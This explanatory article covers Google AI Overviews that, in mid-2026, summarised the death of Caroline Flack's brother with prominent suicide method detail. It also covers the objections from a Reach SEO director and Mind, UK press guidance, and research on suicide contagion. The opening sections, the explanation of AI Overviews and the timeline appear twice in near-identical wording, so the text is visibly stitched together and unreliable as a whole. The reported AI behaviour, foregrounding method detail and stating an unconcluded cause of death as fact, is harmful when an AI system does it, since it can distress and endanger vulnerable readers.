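# Suicide details in Google AI Overviews after the death of Caroline Flack's brother

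## What Google showed about Paul Flack's death and who objected

At the end of June and the start of July 2026, Google Search answered queries about Paul Flack, the brother of the late television presenter Caroline Flack, with an AI-written summary of his death. The summary appeared at the top of the results page and included the reported method of his suicide. Two people publicly objected that Google had given the most prominent place on the page to a kind of detail that British charities ask journalists to leave out. Neither said the details, which came from newspaper reports, were false.

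Caroline Flack hosted the dating show *Love Island* and the talent contest *The X Factor*. She died in February 2020, aged 40, and that August a coroner ruled her death a suicide, according to BBC News' *Caroline Flack inquest*.

Anyone in the UK who is struggling can ring Samaritans free, day or night, on 116 123.

### What an AI Overview is

An AI Overview is the AI-written summary that Google places above the ordinary links on some results pages. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the feature in May 2024, at first for users in the United States. By July 2025 it had spread to more than 200 countries and 40 languages and was reaching 2 billion people a month, according to a Guardian article excerpted in Briefly's *How the 'confident authority' of Google AI Overviews*. Users don't have to request a summary, because Google's systems decide which searches get one.

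A traditional search results page lists other people's pages, each with its headline and a line or two of extract, while an AI Overview is newly written text. UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, reported that a Munich court described the system as evaluating what others have published and restating it in its own words and structure. The overview may therefore not preserve a newspaper's choices about what to put in the headline and what to leave until late in the article.

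An AI Overview often shows a short opening passage, with the rest behind a button. Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that in medical searches, the warning that the answer might contain mistakes came at the end of the expanded text, so people who read only the opening never saw it. In the Flack case, the material that most needed holding back was in the opening passage, which everyone sees.

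### From 21 June to 2 July

Paul Flack, an artist and graphic designer aged 55, died on 21 June 2026 at the Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital, where an ambulance had taken him. Norfolk Police called the death "unexplained at this time" and saw no suspicious circumstances, according to STV News' *Caroline Flack's brother found dead aged 55*.

On Monday 29 June the Norfolk Coroner's Court opened an inquest, which in England and Wales is a coroner's formal inquiry into how a person died. The court heard a provisional cause of death from the post-mortem examination. Ground News' *Caroline Flack's Brother Paul Dead at 55* reports that the area coroner, Yvonne Blake, wanted further enquiries before the circumstances could be fully established. The press reported the death the next day, and some reports repeated what the court had heard about the method. That detail was therefore public, through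 an open court and newspapers, before any AI system repeated it.

The Irish Examiner published *Brother of Caroline Flack dies aged 55, six years after sister's death* (2026) at 3.26 that afternoon. The same night, Nicola Agius saw an Instagram post about the death and typed "Caroline Flack brother" into Google to check whether it was true. The results already included an AI Overview.

Agius is director of SEO and Discover at Reach, one of Britain's largest newspaper publishers, and has more than 15 years' experience in journalism, according to the author note in her article *Google’s Top stories looks broken*. SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the work of getting pages to rank well in search results, and Discover is Google's feed of suggested articles. She described what she had seen in a LinkedIn post. The trade publication Press Gazette followed up by running the same search on the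 morning of Thursday 2 July, and got a similar summary. Its report, *Google AI Overviews give ‘incredibly worrying’ prominence to suicide method* (Tobitt, 2026), was published that day and remains the main account.

### The two summaries

The AI Overview that Agius got confirmed Paul Flack's death, which was all she had wanted to know. By her account, it also gave the cause as suicide at the top of the page, followed by the location, the exact method and the method's effect on his body, and it had sections with subheadings, including one on how he was found. The method and its effect are method detail in the strict sense, meaning any statement of how a person ended their life, from naming the method to describing how it worked. I think most readers would agree that the subheadings made things worse, because they presented a man's death as an encyclopaedia entry.

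## What Google showed about Paul Flack's death and who objected

In late June and early July 2026, Google Search answered queries about Paul Flack, the brother of the late television presenter Caroline Flack, with an AI-written summary of his death at the top of the results page. The summary included how he had reportedly taken his own life. Two people publicly objected that Google had given the most prominent place on the page to a kind of detail that British charities ask journalists to leave out. Neither said the details, which came from newspaper reports, were false.

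Caroline Flack hosted the dating show *Love Island* and the talent contest *The X Factor*. She died in February 2020, aged 40, and a coroner ruled her death a suicide that August, according to BBC News' *Caroline Flack inquest*.

Anyone in the UK who is struggling can ring Samaritans free, day or night, on 116 123.

### What an AI Overview is

An AI Overview is the AI-written summary that Google places above the ordinary links on some results pages. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the feature in May 2024, at first for users in the United States. By July 2025 it was available in more than 200 countries and 40 languages and reached 2 billion people a month, according to a Guardian article excerpted in Briefly's *How the 'confident authority' of Google AI Overviews*. Google's systems decide which searches get a summary, so people see one without asking for it.

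An older results page lists other people's pages, each with its headline and a line or two of extract, while an AI Overview is newly written text. UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, reported that a Munich court described it this way, saying the system evaluates what others have published and restates it in its own words and structure. The Overview may therefore not preserve a newspaper's choices about what to put in the headline and what to leave until late in the article.

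An AI Overview often shows a short opening, with a button that opens the rest. Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* describes this layout for medical searches, where the warning that the answer might contain mistakes came at the end of the expanded text, so readers who stopped at the opening never saw it. In the Flack case, by contrast, the material that most needed to be withheld was in the opening, which everyone sees.

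### From 21 June to 2 July

Paul Flack, an artist and graphic designer aged 55, died on 21 June 2026 at the Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital, where an ambulance had taken him. Norfolk Police called the death "unexplained at this time" and saw no suspicious circumstances, according to STV News' *Caroline Flack's brother found dead aged 55*.

On Monday 29 June, Norfolk Coroner's Court opened an inquest, the formal inquiry into how a person died, into Paul Flack's death. The court heard a provisional cause of death from the post-mortem examination. Ground News' *Caroline Flack's Brother Paul Dead at 55* reported that the area coroner, Yvonne Blake, wanted further enquiries to fully establish the circumstances. The press reported the death on 30 June, and some reports repeated what the court had heard about the method. This detail was therefore public through the court and newspapers before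 any AI system used it.

The Irish Examiner's *Brother of Caroline Flack dies aged 55, six years after sister's death* (2026) went online at 3.26 that afternoon. The same night, Nicola Agius saw an Instagram post about the death and typed "Caroline Flack brother" into Google to check whether it was true. Google returned an AI Overview.

Agius is director of SEO and Discover at the newspaper publisher Reach and has worked in journalism for more than 15 years, according to the biographical note on her *Google's Top stories looks broken*. SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the work of getting pages to rank well in search results, and Discover is Google's feed of suggested articles. She posted on LinkedIn about what she had seen. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, ran the same search on the morning of Thursday 2 July and got a similar summary. It published Tobitt's report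 on both searches, *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method* (2026), that day, and the report remains the main account of the affair.

### The two summaries

The AI Overview that Agius got confirmed the death, which was all she had wanted to know. By her account, it also stated at the top of the page that Paul Flack had died by suicide, and it gave the location, the exact method and the effect of that method on his body. The method and its effect are both method detail, meaning any statement of how a person ended their life, from naming the method to describing how it worked. He had died only nine days earlier, and the overview set out his death under subheadings, like an encyclopaedia entry, with one section on how he was found.

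Press Gazette searched the same three words about a day and a half later. The first two paragraphs of Google's summary stated the method above any link to a publisher, so someone who wanted only the bare fact of the death could not easily avoid it. The first new line behind the "show more" button repeated the method and added further detail, so a reader hoping to learn about the man's life would see it again before anything else.

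The two accounts differ in some details. Agius put the statement of suicide at the top of the page but, in her post as Tobitt quotes it, did not specify how far down the method appeared. Tobitt places the method in the opening paragraphs and mentions no subheadings. Google's system may have rewritten the text between Tuesday night and Thursday morning, or the two observers may have described different parts of much the same text. Tobitt also mentions an AI Overview on the cause of death that cited the Times and Metro, but does not give the search that produced it. It could be the same summary or a third one.

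The evidence consists of two sightings and one main news report. Nobody is known to have repeated the search from many accounts, hour by hour, or with different wording. The evidence is therefore too limited to estimate how often Google showed the method or how many people saw it. The figure of 2 billion users a month does not help, because it covers AI Overviews on all subjects. These gaps cast little doubt on whether Google showed the method at all.

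Two weeks later, Google disputed poor test results for its AI search features published by Common Sense Media, a child-safety group. The company said that the prompts did not reflect typical use and that many of the results could not be reproduced, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026). Neither objection would be very convincing in the Flack case. "Caroline Flack brother" is a very typical search for the day the news broke, and a second person did reproduce the result, although that person was a journalist looking for it.

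The question could also have been answered without naming a method. STV News reported that Paul Flack had died, when and in which hospital, and what the police had said, but it did not name the method. It ended with contact details for four support services, a practice known as signposting. It is unclear whether either AI Overview included any signposting, because neither description mentions a helpline or the lack of one.

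### Agius and Mind

Agius, who works with journalists, wrote that the summary went against Samaritans' media guidelines and asked Google to "think twice about how your AI handles sensitive subjects". Tobitt called the display a breach of the reporting guidelines of Samaritans and Mind. She noted that these guidelines also feature in the Editors' Code, the code of practice for publishers that belong to the press regulator IPSO.

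Agius's job is to bring search traffic to Reach's titles, and AI Overviews compete for the same readers. At least one Reach newspaper had also printed the method, so the first complaint came from inside an industry that had supplied the details. Even so, Press Gazette's own search largely confirmed her description of the page.

The second came from outside it, from Lois Sparkes, head of safeguarding at the mental health charity Mind. Press Gazette's headline quotes her phrase "incredibly worrying" and applies it to the prominence that AI Overviews gave to the method. Sparkes used the phrase more broadly, saying it was incredibly worrying, and disappointing, that "some press coverage and AI overviews" referred to methods of suicide at all. She was criticising newspapers as well as Google, and her first objection was to the inclusion of methods.

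She told Press Gazette that seeing such summaries so prominently could be very distressing, and that some had little signposting to mental health support. She also said AI Overviews create "an illusion of definitiveness", making sensitive and uncertain matters look like concrete fact. She wanted companies that profit from the feature to spend more on keeping harmful information out of it, and regulators to hold AI Overviews that cover news to the standards of traditional media.

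Mind was already worried about the feature. Its chief executive, Sarah Hughes, had launched an inquiry into AI and mental health, saying that vulnerable people were getting "dangerously incorrect guidance on mental health", the Patient Information Forum reported. Google could, in principle, answer that complaint by making its summaries more accurate. The Flack summary is a harder case because a more accurate summary of the same newspaper reports might still have included the method.

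### What Google did, and what the coroner has yet to decide

On 2 July, Press Gazette's article ended by saying that it had asked Google for comment. The ending was the same in late July, and no public reply from Google about the Flack summary had come to light by early December 2026. Speaking about AI Overviews generally, a Google spokesperson told the Guardian that they encourage people to seek professional medical advice and often mention it in the summary itself "when appropriate", as the Irish Examiner reported in its piece on health searches. That statement concerns people who want medical guidance, but Agius was checking a news story.

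It is also unknown whether Google changed the summary. No later test of the search seems to have been published, and Google has altered results without announcing it before, so its silence would not settle the matter. In January 2026, after the Guardian reported misleading AI Overviews about liver tests, the summaries disappeared for some of the searches. Slightly reworded searches still produced them at first, but stopped doing so some hours after the report was published. Google told the newspaper that it does not comment on individual removals, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its separate conversational search feature. Something similar may have happened to "Caroline Flack brother" in the days after 2 July, but there is no evidence either way.

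The inquest also appears unresolved in the public record. Ground News and Soap Central's *What happened to Paul Flack?* both give 23 October 2026 as the date of the full hearing. Neither is a strong source, but Sparkes also put the full inquest in October in her statement to Press Gazette. By early December, no news reports had appeared of the hearing or of a conclusion by the coroner. The hearing may have gone ahead unreported, or the coroner may have postponed it. Entries in the public register, Norfolk County Council's *Coroners Inquest*, show gaps of a few months to about two and a half years between opening and hearing, so a delay would not be unusual.

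The lack of an inquest conclusion is relevant to Sparkes's point about definitiveness. On 30 June the court had a provisional medical cause of death, and the coroner wanted more enquiries before establishing the circumstances. An inquest decides, among other things, whether a person meant to die. By Agius's account, the AI Overview she read that night stated suicide as a fact, nearly four months before the inquest was due to decide the question.

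## What counts as too much detail in reporting a suicide

Google's summary broke the reporting guidelines of two charities, as Tobitt reported. She also reported that the Editors' Code includes those guidelines, but it does not, and it lets newspapers print things that the charities ask them to leave out. The Code binds the publishers that sign up to it, while the charities can only advise.

### Four kinds of information

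A report may state that a person died by suicide and name the method. It may also describe how the method worked, including the materials, the steps and the effect on the body, and give the place or the circumstances in which someone found the person. People often fail to distinguish these kinds of detail, but an editor can report that a death was a suicide without reporting any of the rest.

Only the name of the method and the description of how it worked are clearly method detail; the statement that someone died by suicide is not. The place and the discovery are less clear-cut, because either can reveal the method even if it isn't named. According to Agius, Google's summary included the method, how it worked, the place and the discovery.

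### What the charities and the World Health Organization advise

The current edition of Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* dates from June 2026, the month Paul Flack died. It advises journalists to avoid reporting methods, particularly in headlines, and the same advice comes first in *10 top tips for reporting suicide*, Samaritans' short version for newsrooms. The charity is more selective about location, asking journalists to leave out details of public places and never to describe a site as known for suicides. It also asks them not to link a report to earlier stories about suicide. This was awkward here, since Paul Flack's death made national news because of his sister, but a reporter could still identify him as her brother without recounting her death.

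Mind gives shorter and broader advice. It asks journalists not to mention specific methods or locations, whether public or private, and not to speculate about why someone took their own life. It refers them to Samaritans for fuller guidance.

The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023, fourth version) also tells media professionals not to describe the method or name the site. If editors decide to include the method anyway, it advises them to mention it only once, in the most general terms and away from the prominent parts of the story. It rules out the word "suicide" in headlines unless the story is about prevention.

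All of this is advice, and the bodies that publish it have no power to penalise a newspaper that ignores it, though the newspaper may face criticism. Samaritans calls its guidelines "advisory" and says it does not intend to limit press freedom. Mind introduces its language guide by saying it is not "policing". The World Health Organization encourages journalists to also draw on local guidelines and cultural standards.

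### What the Editors' Code requires

Publishers that join IPSO agree by contract to follow the Editors' Code. A committee of editors and lay members writes the Code, and IPSO enforces it. A publication that loses a case must print the ruling in full, as prominently as IPSO requires. Most traditional publishers belong to IPSO, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Samaritans*, but some have joined another regulator, Impress, and the Guardian and the Financial Times have their own arrangements.

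Clause 5 of the Editors' Code of Practice covers suicide in one sentence. The version in force since January 2025 reads, in part, "care should be taken to avoid excessive detail of the method used" (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026). Its stated purpose is to prevent "simulative acts", meaning copying, and editors must also take into account the media's right to report legal proceedings. Press Gazette's *How editors can save lives by taking special care* picked out "simulative" as the key word when the clause was new, but "excessive" matters more in the Flack case.

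The clause does not bar newspapers from naming a method. *The Editors' Codebook*, the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's handbook, says that naming the method may be relevant but practical specifics are likely to be excessive. IPSO's *Reporting on suicide* (2023) suggests asking whether readers need the detail to understand the events. It advises editors to identify everything in an article that concerns the method, ask why they would publish it, and then consider how to present it. IPSO concedes that research cannot quantify the risk of each detail, so editors, and ultimately its complaints committee, have to use judgement.

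Two complaints from 2018 show roughly how much detail is too much. Both concerned local newspaper reports of the same inquest into a death by an unusual method. The Gloucestershire Echo named the method but left out the practical information a reader would need to copy it, and IPSO found no breach. The Northampton Chronicle & Echo printed that information, and IPSO upheld the complaint.

### Whether the Code includes the charities' guidelines

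Clause 5 mentions neither Samaritans nor Mind. The handbook's chapter on the clause doesn't mention Mind either, but it links to Samaritans' guidance, which the Editors' Code of Practice Committee describes as "not binding" but potentially helpful. IPSO takes the same position in *Relaunched Samaritans media guidelines can help journalists report suicide responsibly*. Publishers must uphold the Code, but IPSO only encourages journalists to consider Samaritans' perspective.

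The strongest evidence that Samaritans' guidelines were not already part of the Code is a request the charity made in 2023, when the committee was reviewing the Code. Samaritans asked the committee to remove or replace the word "excessive", arguing that it could mislead journalists into believing it was safe to name a method. The charity said it now rarely saw excessive detail in print, but that reports frequently made the method clear, sometimes in the headline.

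Samaritans also wanted the clause to cover new methods, celebrity deaths, harmful online material and signposting. The Editors’ Code of Practice Committee kept the clause as it was and put further advice in the handbook. It reasoned in its *2023 Editors’ Code of Practice Review Report* that training and contact with the charity had already improved coverage without restricting the right to report important stories. Another review opened in January 2026, with submissions due by 10 April, as the committee announced in *Editors’ Code of Practice to be reviewed in public consultation* (2026). The deadline was about ten weeks before Paul Flack died, so no submission could have cited his case.

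Newspapers do not have to follow the guidelines, but most readers would take "included" in Tobitt's sentence to mean that they do. A more charitable reading is possible, because the Code and the guidelines share an aim and the Code's handbook refers editors to Samaritans.

### What this means for the newspapers

An IPSO member newspaper did not break the Code just by naming Paul Flack's method, because Clause 5 expressly protects reports of what a coroner's court has heard. In a fairly close precedent from 2020, IPSO rejected a complaint about a Bucks Free Press inquest report that named an emerging method. The newspaper had argued that it could not report the cause of death accurately without naming the method, because the registered cause included the name.

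Newspapers made different choices about reporting the method. Google cited the Times for it, but Tobitt found that by the morning of 2 July the linked Times story did not contain it, while the Daily Star and Metro still did. If the Times removed the detail, it may have been following the charities' advice, reconsidering its position under the Code, or responding to a complaint.

Tobitt mentions no IPSO complaint, ruling or notice to editors about the coverage. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee notes that IPSO has accepted complaints from third parties, so a complaint would not have to come from the family.

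### The summary, item by item

The table applies press standards to Google's summary. Whether those standards should apply to Google at all is a separate argument. The verdicts are based on descriptions by Agius and Tobitt.

| Kind of content | Samaritans and Mind | World Health Organization | Editors' Code, as IPSO applies it | Did the summary meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That he died by suicide | No objection to the bare fact | Keep the word out of headlines | Allowed if accurate | Largely, apart from its certainty (last row) |
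| The name of the method | Leave out | Leave out; otherwise once, in general terms | Allowed unless excessive | Code: probably. The others: no |
| How the method worked | Leave out | Leave out | Likely to be excessive unless it explains the events | Code: doubtful. The others: no |
| The place | Samaritans: leave out public places. Mind: leave out specific locations | Leave out | Can count as a detail of the method | Mind and WHO: no. Samaritans and Code: unclear |
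| How he was found | Samaritans: select inquest details carefully. Mind: no specific advice | No separate rule | Avoid gratuitous detail that intrudes on grief | Doubtful |
| Where to get help | Include | Include, ideally at the start | Good practice, not a duty | Unknown |
| Certainty before the inquest | Do not speculate about the reasons | For celebrities, wait until the cause is known | Distinguish conjecture from fact | WHO: no, if the advice extends to relatives. Code: doubtful |

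The summary that Press Gazette saw failed most clearly in describing the method, because it went well beyond the single general mention that even the World Health Organization's fallback guidance allows. If a newspaper had published the same details, the effect on the body would have been the most likely to breach the Code. An editor could have replied that it was medical evidence heard in open court, and IPSO would then have had to decide whether readers needed it.

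The account of the discovery raises a separate problem under Clause 4 of the Code, which covers intrusion into grief or shock and requires sensitive publication. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee describes this clause and the one on method detail together as a "twin test", so a report can avoid excessive detail about the method and still fail because it is gratuitous. An account of the discovery seems to explain nothing to someone who only wanted to know whether a man had died.

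The charities and the World Health Organization recommend signposting readers to support organisations. IPSO lists this among the matters that fall outside the Code but that editors may find helpful. Samaritans told the 2023 review that its daily monitoring had found a decline in articles mentioning support organisations, while the Editors' Code of Practice Committee credited the industry with increasing them.

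Sparkes did not link her complaint about signposting to the Flack summary, so the evidence does not show that Google failed to signpost help there. A helpline number would not have been enough to fix the summary, because under the guidelines journalists should both leave out the method and say where help is available.

Sparkes also argued that naming methods was out of line with the charities' guidance "not least because the full inquest is not until October". Mind's published tips do not mention inquests. The closest support for this objection is the World Health Organization's advice to wait when nobody yet knows how a celebrity died. Paul Flack was not a celebrity, but the public was interested in him because of his sister's fame, so the reason for waiting seems much the same.

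Clause 1 of the Code, on accuracy, requires the press to distinguish conjecture from fact. A newspaper can easily do this by writing that the court heard a provisional cause of death and that the inquest continues. Agius's description suggests that Google's summary dropped this qualification, although she did not reproduce the full text.

Even reports of an inquest's opening that seem careful can be wrong. The Didcot Herald and the Oxford Mail quoted a coroner as saying that a child had a "well-known mental health history". The reporter had misheard the coroner, who had said there was no known history. IPSO upheld the mother's complaint under the accuracy clause.

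### Harder cases

The charities' advice is hardest to apply to inquest reports. UK Inquest Law Blog's *New press guidance on 'Reporting on Suicide'* (2023) sets out the legal case for openness, which is that the law should curtail reporting of what people say in open court only when strictly necessary. Samaritans accepts that coroners need explicit detail but considers it often inappropriate for a wider audience.

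IPSO's rulings fall between these positions. The Lancaster Guardian printed a physical detail that the coroner had treated as key to her conclusion that a death was intentional. According to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, IPSO decided that the detail was not excessive because it explained her conclusion. The Forester printed a practical detail about a method and said it wanted to address local rumours. IPSO accepted that reporting the inquest was in the public interest but upheld the complaint because the detail might lead people to copy the method.

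On this approach, the newspapers had a weaker justification for naming Paul Flack's method in June than they might have after a full hearing. The coroner had not yet reached a conclusion that the method could help explain. Naming it was part of reporting the day's proceedings accurately, which carries some weight under the Code, but readers learned little from it about why he died or whether he had meant to.

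Sometimes the method itself is a public safety issue, for instance because a new method is spreading or an authority has failed to deal with a known danger. Clause 5 has a public-interest exception, and the Editors' Code of Practice Committee lists protecting public health or safety among the grounds for it. An editor who relies on the exception must show that they reasonably believed publication would serve the public interest and be proportionate to it. Samaritans argued in 2023 that reports should never name new methods, even when covering an inquest, because the name alone gives enough information to promote them.

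Editors can avoid much of this conflict by asking what people need to know to be safer. IPSO's guest blog *Reporting suicides that take place at outdoor locations* recommends giving essential information, such as a road closure, and saying as little as possible about the incident itself. Similarly, a newspaper can report that an authority failed, and what the coroner wants it to change, without explaining how anyone could exploit the failure. The conflict is harder to avoid when a warning works only if parents or teachers can recognise the danger. A newspaper may then have to name the method, but it has no obvious reason to explain how the method works. Neither Agius nor Tobitt mentioned a safety reason of this kind for the detail in the Flack summary.

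A biography of someone long dead is also difficult because the guidelines were written for news. The Code covers newspapers, magazines and their websites, so it would apply to a newspaper extract from a book but not to the book itself. Clause 5 has no time limit, although IPSO considers how far material is already public when an editor pleads the public interest. A biographer may need to describe the method to settle an old dispute about whether the person meant to die. The person's last letters may be the best evidence, but Samaritans and the World Health Organization ask journalists not to report the contents of suicide notes.

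That advice is sensible for a news story written in an afternoon but too strict for a historian. Even so, historians seldom have reason to explain how the method works. The passage of time weakens the case against naming a method much more than the case against explaining it, because a reader could still copy a clear explanation a century later.

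## Whether reporting a suicide leads to more suicides

The charities and the World Health Organization advise against giving details of the method because they believe that some coverage of suicide leads to more suicides. Researchers call this an imitation effect, or the Werther effect, after a 1774 Goethe novel whose publication reportedly preceded a rise in suicides among young men in Europe. The evidence for the effect is fairly good when the person who died was a celebrity, and much weaker otherwise.

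### How coverage could do harm, or prevent it

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways in which coverage might lead to deaths. Readers may identify with the person who died, especially if that person was admired. Frequent coverage may make suicide seem a normal response to difficulties, and some articles make it seem inevitable. A report that gives the method brings it to mind, so a reader already considering suicide may be more likely to choose that method.

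Leaving out the method addresses only the last of these. A newspaper can omit the method and still romanticise a death, or write about it so often that suicide seems common. Google could have removed every detail of the method from its summary of Paul Flack's death without removing every risk the researchers describe.

Coverage may also protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide until others talk him out of it. In the first study of the effect, news reports about people who had got through a suicidal crisis were associated with a fall in later suicides, according to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*.

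Trials have since tested the idea more directly. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues pooled them in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (2022) and concluded that such stories appear to reduce suicidal thoughts in people with some vulnerability. They found too little evidence to say whether the stories also make people more willing to seek help. Trials are better evidence of cause than counts of deaths before and after a news story, but these trials measured suicidal thoughts, not deaths, and most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide.

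Speaking openly about suicidal thoughts may not always help. In January 2022 the Belgian singer Stromae performed a song about his own suicidal thoughts on a French television news programme with more than 7.3 million viewers. *The impact of the live broadcast of Stromae's song L'enfer* reports that hospital admissions for suicide attempts rose among women aged 20 to 24 six days later, while calls to the national helpline did not increase. The study found no similar rise in the general population or in other young age groups, so the result may be due to chance. The song is also more about struggle than recovery, which makes it a poor test of the protective effect.

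### The 2020 meta-analysis

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues did a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They searched the literature up to September 2019 and found 31 studies that compared suicides before and after media coverage, with a follow-up of two months or less. They judged 20 to be at moderate risk of bias and the other 11 at serious risk, and used only the 20 for their main results.

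The researchers expressed the results as rate ratios. A rate ratio is the suicide rate after the coverage divided by the rate they would have expected without it, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

| Comparison | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suicides, after coverage of a celebrity's suicide | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days (7 to 60) |
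| Suicides by the same method, after coverage that reported the celebrity's method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days (14 to 60) |
| All suicides, for each additional article about suicide in general | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day (1 to 8) |

Coverage of entertainers was associated with a larger rise in suicides (a ratio of 1.17) than coverage of other celebrities (1.08). The effect varied a lot between studies, so 1.13 is an average over very different events. Some of the people counted as celebrities were regional politicians whom most people had probably never heard of.

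The five studies in the last row found no clear effect of general reporting, but they do not rule out a sizeable one. They covered reporting of every kind, including some about celebrities and some about suicide as a social issue, so the row does not show the effect of reporting only the suicides of people who were not celebrities. Harmful and protective articles may have cancelled each other out. The ratio is for a single extra article, whereas the celebrity ratios are for a whole wave of coverage. If the effect of each article multiplied, 20 extra articles would be associated with about 4% more suicides, with a confidence interval from 6% fewer to 17% more.

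The figure of 1.30 compares deaths by the celebrity's method before and after coverage that reported the method, not coverage that gave the method with coverage that left it out. None of the studies graded the articles against reporting guidelines, so the meta-analysis cannot show how many deaths newspapers would have prevented by withholding the method.

### What the ratios mean in numbers

Suppose that 100 people in a population would ordinarily die by suicide in the coming month, 40 of them by one method. A celebrity then dies by that method, and the press reports it. A ratio of 1.13 means 113 deaths instead of 100, with a confidence interval of 8 to 18 additional deaths. A ratio of 1.30 means 52 deaths by that method instead of 40, an increase of 12, with a range of about 7 to 18.

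The 13 extra deaths overall include the 12 extra deaths by the same method. Taken literally, this means deaths by all other methods would rise only from 60 to 61, but that result depends heavily on the assumption that the method ordinarily accounts for 40 deaths. If it accounted for 10, the same ratio would add 3, leaving 10 of the 13 extra deaths to other methods. The two ratios also come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so subtracting one increase from the other is only a rough illustration.

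The example helps to answer the common doubt about whether reporting details of the method only changes how people die. If it did, deaths by the reported method would rise from 40 to 52 while the total stayed at 100. The rise in the total suggests that at least some of the people who died after celebrity coverage would otherwise have lived through the month.

In the University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020), David Gunnell and Lucy Biddle applied the 13% figure to the UK, where an average of 542 people a month died by suicide in 2018, and estimated about 70 additional deaths. Their editorial appeared a month after Caroline Flack died, but the 70 is an illustration based on the average celebrity suicide, not a count of extra deaths after hers.

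### Which details matter, and whether better reporting helps

*Is the narrative the message?* (Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed a large set of news reports from Toronto by the type of story they told. An earlier analysis of the same reports had linked method detail, and wording that presented suicide as inevitable, to more suicides afterwards. The odds of a later rise in suicides were about a third higher for articles with the method in the headline and about a tenth higher for articles with it in the text, but in one of the two versions of that calculation both confidence intervals just included no difference. The word "suicide" in a headline made almost no difference, although the World Health Organization advises against it.

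The best recent British evidence is *How does news coverage of suicide affect suicidal behaviour* (Marzano, Spence and colleagues, 2025). It compared 38,595 UK news items published between 2017 and 2023 with 278 suspected suicides at and around one location with an unusually large number of deaths. More coverage was associated with slightly more deaths, generally within a day or two. The strongest weekly correlation was 0.27, which would account for only about 7% of the week-to-week variation in deaths.

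Marzano and colleagues found that earlier news coverage predicted later deaths at the location, but earlier deaths there did not. This makes it less likely that a run of deaths produced both the coverage and the deaths that followed, although coverage could predict deaths without causing them.

The link was clearest in 2018 and 2019, when newspapers repeatedly covered the same few incidents. From 2020 to 2023, newspapers ran fewer stories with less repetition, and coverage no longer predicted later deaths. Less harmful reporting may explain the change, but the researchers also had only 103 reports about the location from the later period, compared with 247 from the earlier one, which made an effect harder to detect.

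The researchers had also expected a stronger link for headlines that gave the method or location, but did not find one. This counts against the view that details of the method cause most of the harm. But about four in five of the reports on this location had such a headline, so there were few headlines without these details to compare them with.

If some reporting causes deaths, better reporting should prevent them, and this may have happened in Austria after experts issued media guidelines in 1987. In *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) pooled the three studies that compared suicides before and after the release of guidelines. Austria had the largest fall, and it was clearest in regions where the media worked closely with the experts, as one would expect if reporting made the difference. However, the Austrian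 study compared 17 years with the following 18, and much else must have changed in the country in that time.

After national guidelines came out in Canada, journalists in Ontario depicted methods less often and included messages of hope about four times as often, but the number of suicides did not change, according to *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario*.

Scotti Requena and colleagues estimated that suicides fell by an average of 3% after guidelines were introduced (ratio 0.97, interval 0.84 to 1.11). The true effect could be anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. They found stronger evidence that guidelines change what journalists write. Across 12 studies, the share of reports that followed advice not to describe the method rose by about a third.

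### Objections to the evidence

Most of this research counts deaths across whole populations, so the researchers do not know whether the people who died had seen the coverage. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reply that studies of individuals have found harmful effects on mood and suicidal thoughts, especially in people who had considered suicide before. The rise in deaths by the same method the celebrity used also suggests that coverage has an effect, because a general worsening of people's circumstances would not obviously increase deaths by that method more than by others.

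Something other than the coverage might still explain the rise. Suicides vary with the seasons and the economy, and a celebrity may happen to die when suicides are already increasing. The better studies account for seasons and long-term trends. Those that also adjusted for other factors found, if anything, a slightly larger effect, with a ratio of 1.17 against 1.12 for the rest. Unrelated causes are also unlikely to have kept appearing just after celebrities died, in different countries and decades.

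The effect of the coverage is harder to separate from the effect of the news itself. Fans may be distressed because someone they loved has died, which they would learn from even the most careful report. A before-and-after study cannot show how much of the rise more restrained coverage would have prevented.

Publication bias is a more serious worry. Researchers who find no effect may not publish, which would make the average effect in the published studies too large. The meta-analysis showed signs of this for total suicides and acknowledges that it may have overestimated the effect. It found no sign of this in the studies of deaths by the same method, but a test on only 11 studies can easily miss it. Adding the studies at serious risk of bias lowered the main ratio only to 1.10, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't account for unpublished studies.

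Some published studies, including a British one, found no increase in suicides after a suicide was reported. But after the American actor Robin Williams died in August 2014, suicides in the United States rose for the rest of the year, as *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* documents. Researchers put the increase at about 10% and found similar increases in Canada and Australia.

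In *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021) repeated the analysis for those two countries. They expected 1,949 suicides between August and December 2014, and there were 2,051. The difference of 102 was within the range their model allowed for chance.

The paper suggests that Williams may have been less popular in Britain, or that British newspapers may have been more restrained, although other journalists strongly criticised the coverage at the time. It also considers better support services for middle-aged men, and the possibility that celebrity coverage has no such effect in Britain. It has no direct evidence for any of these explanations. The observed total was about 5% higher than expected, so the result is compatible with a modest effect or none.

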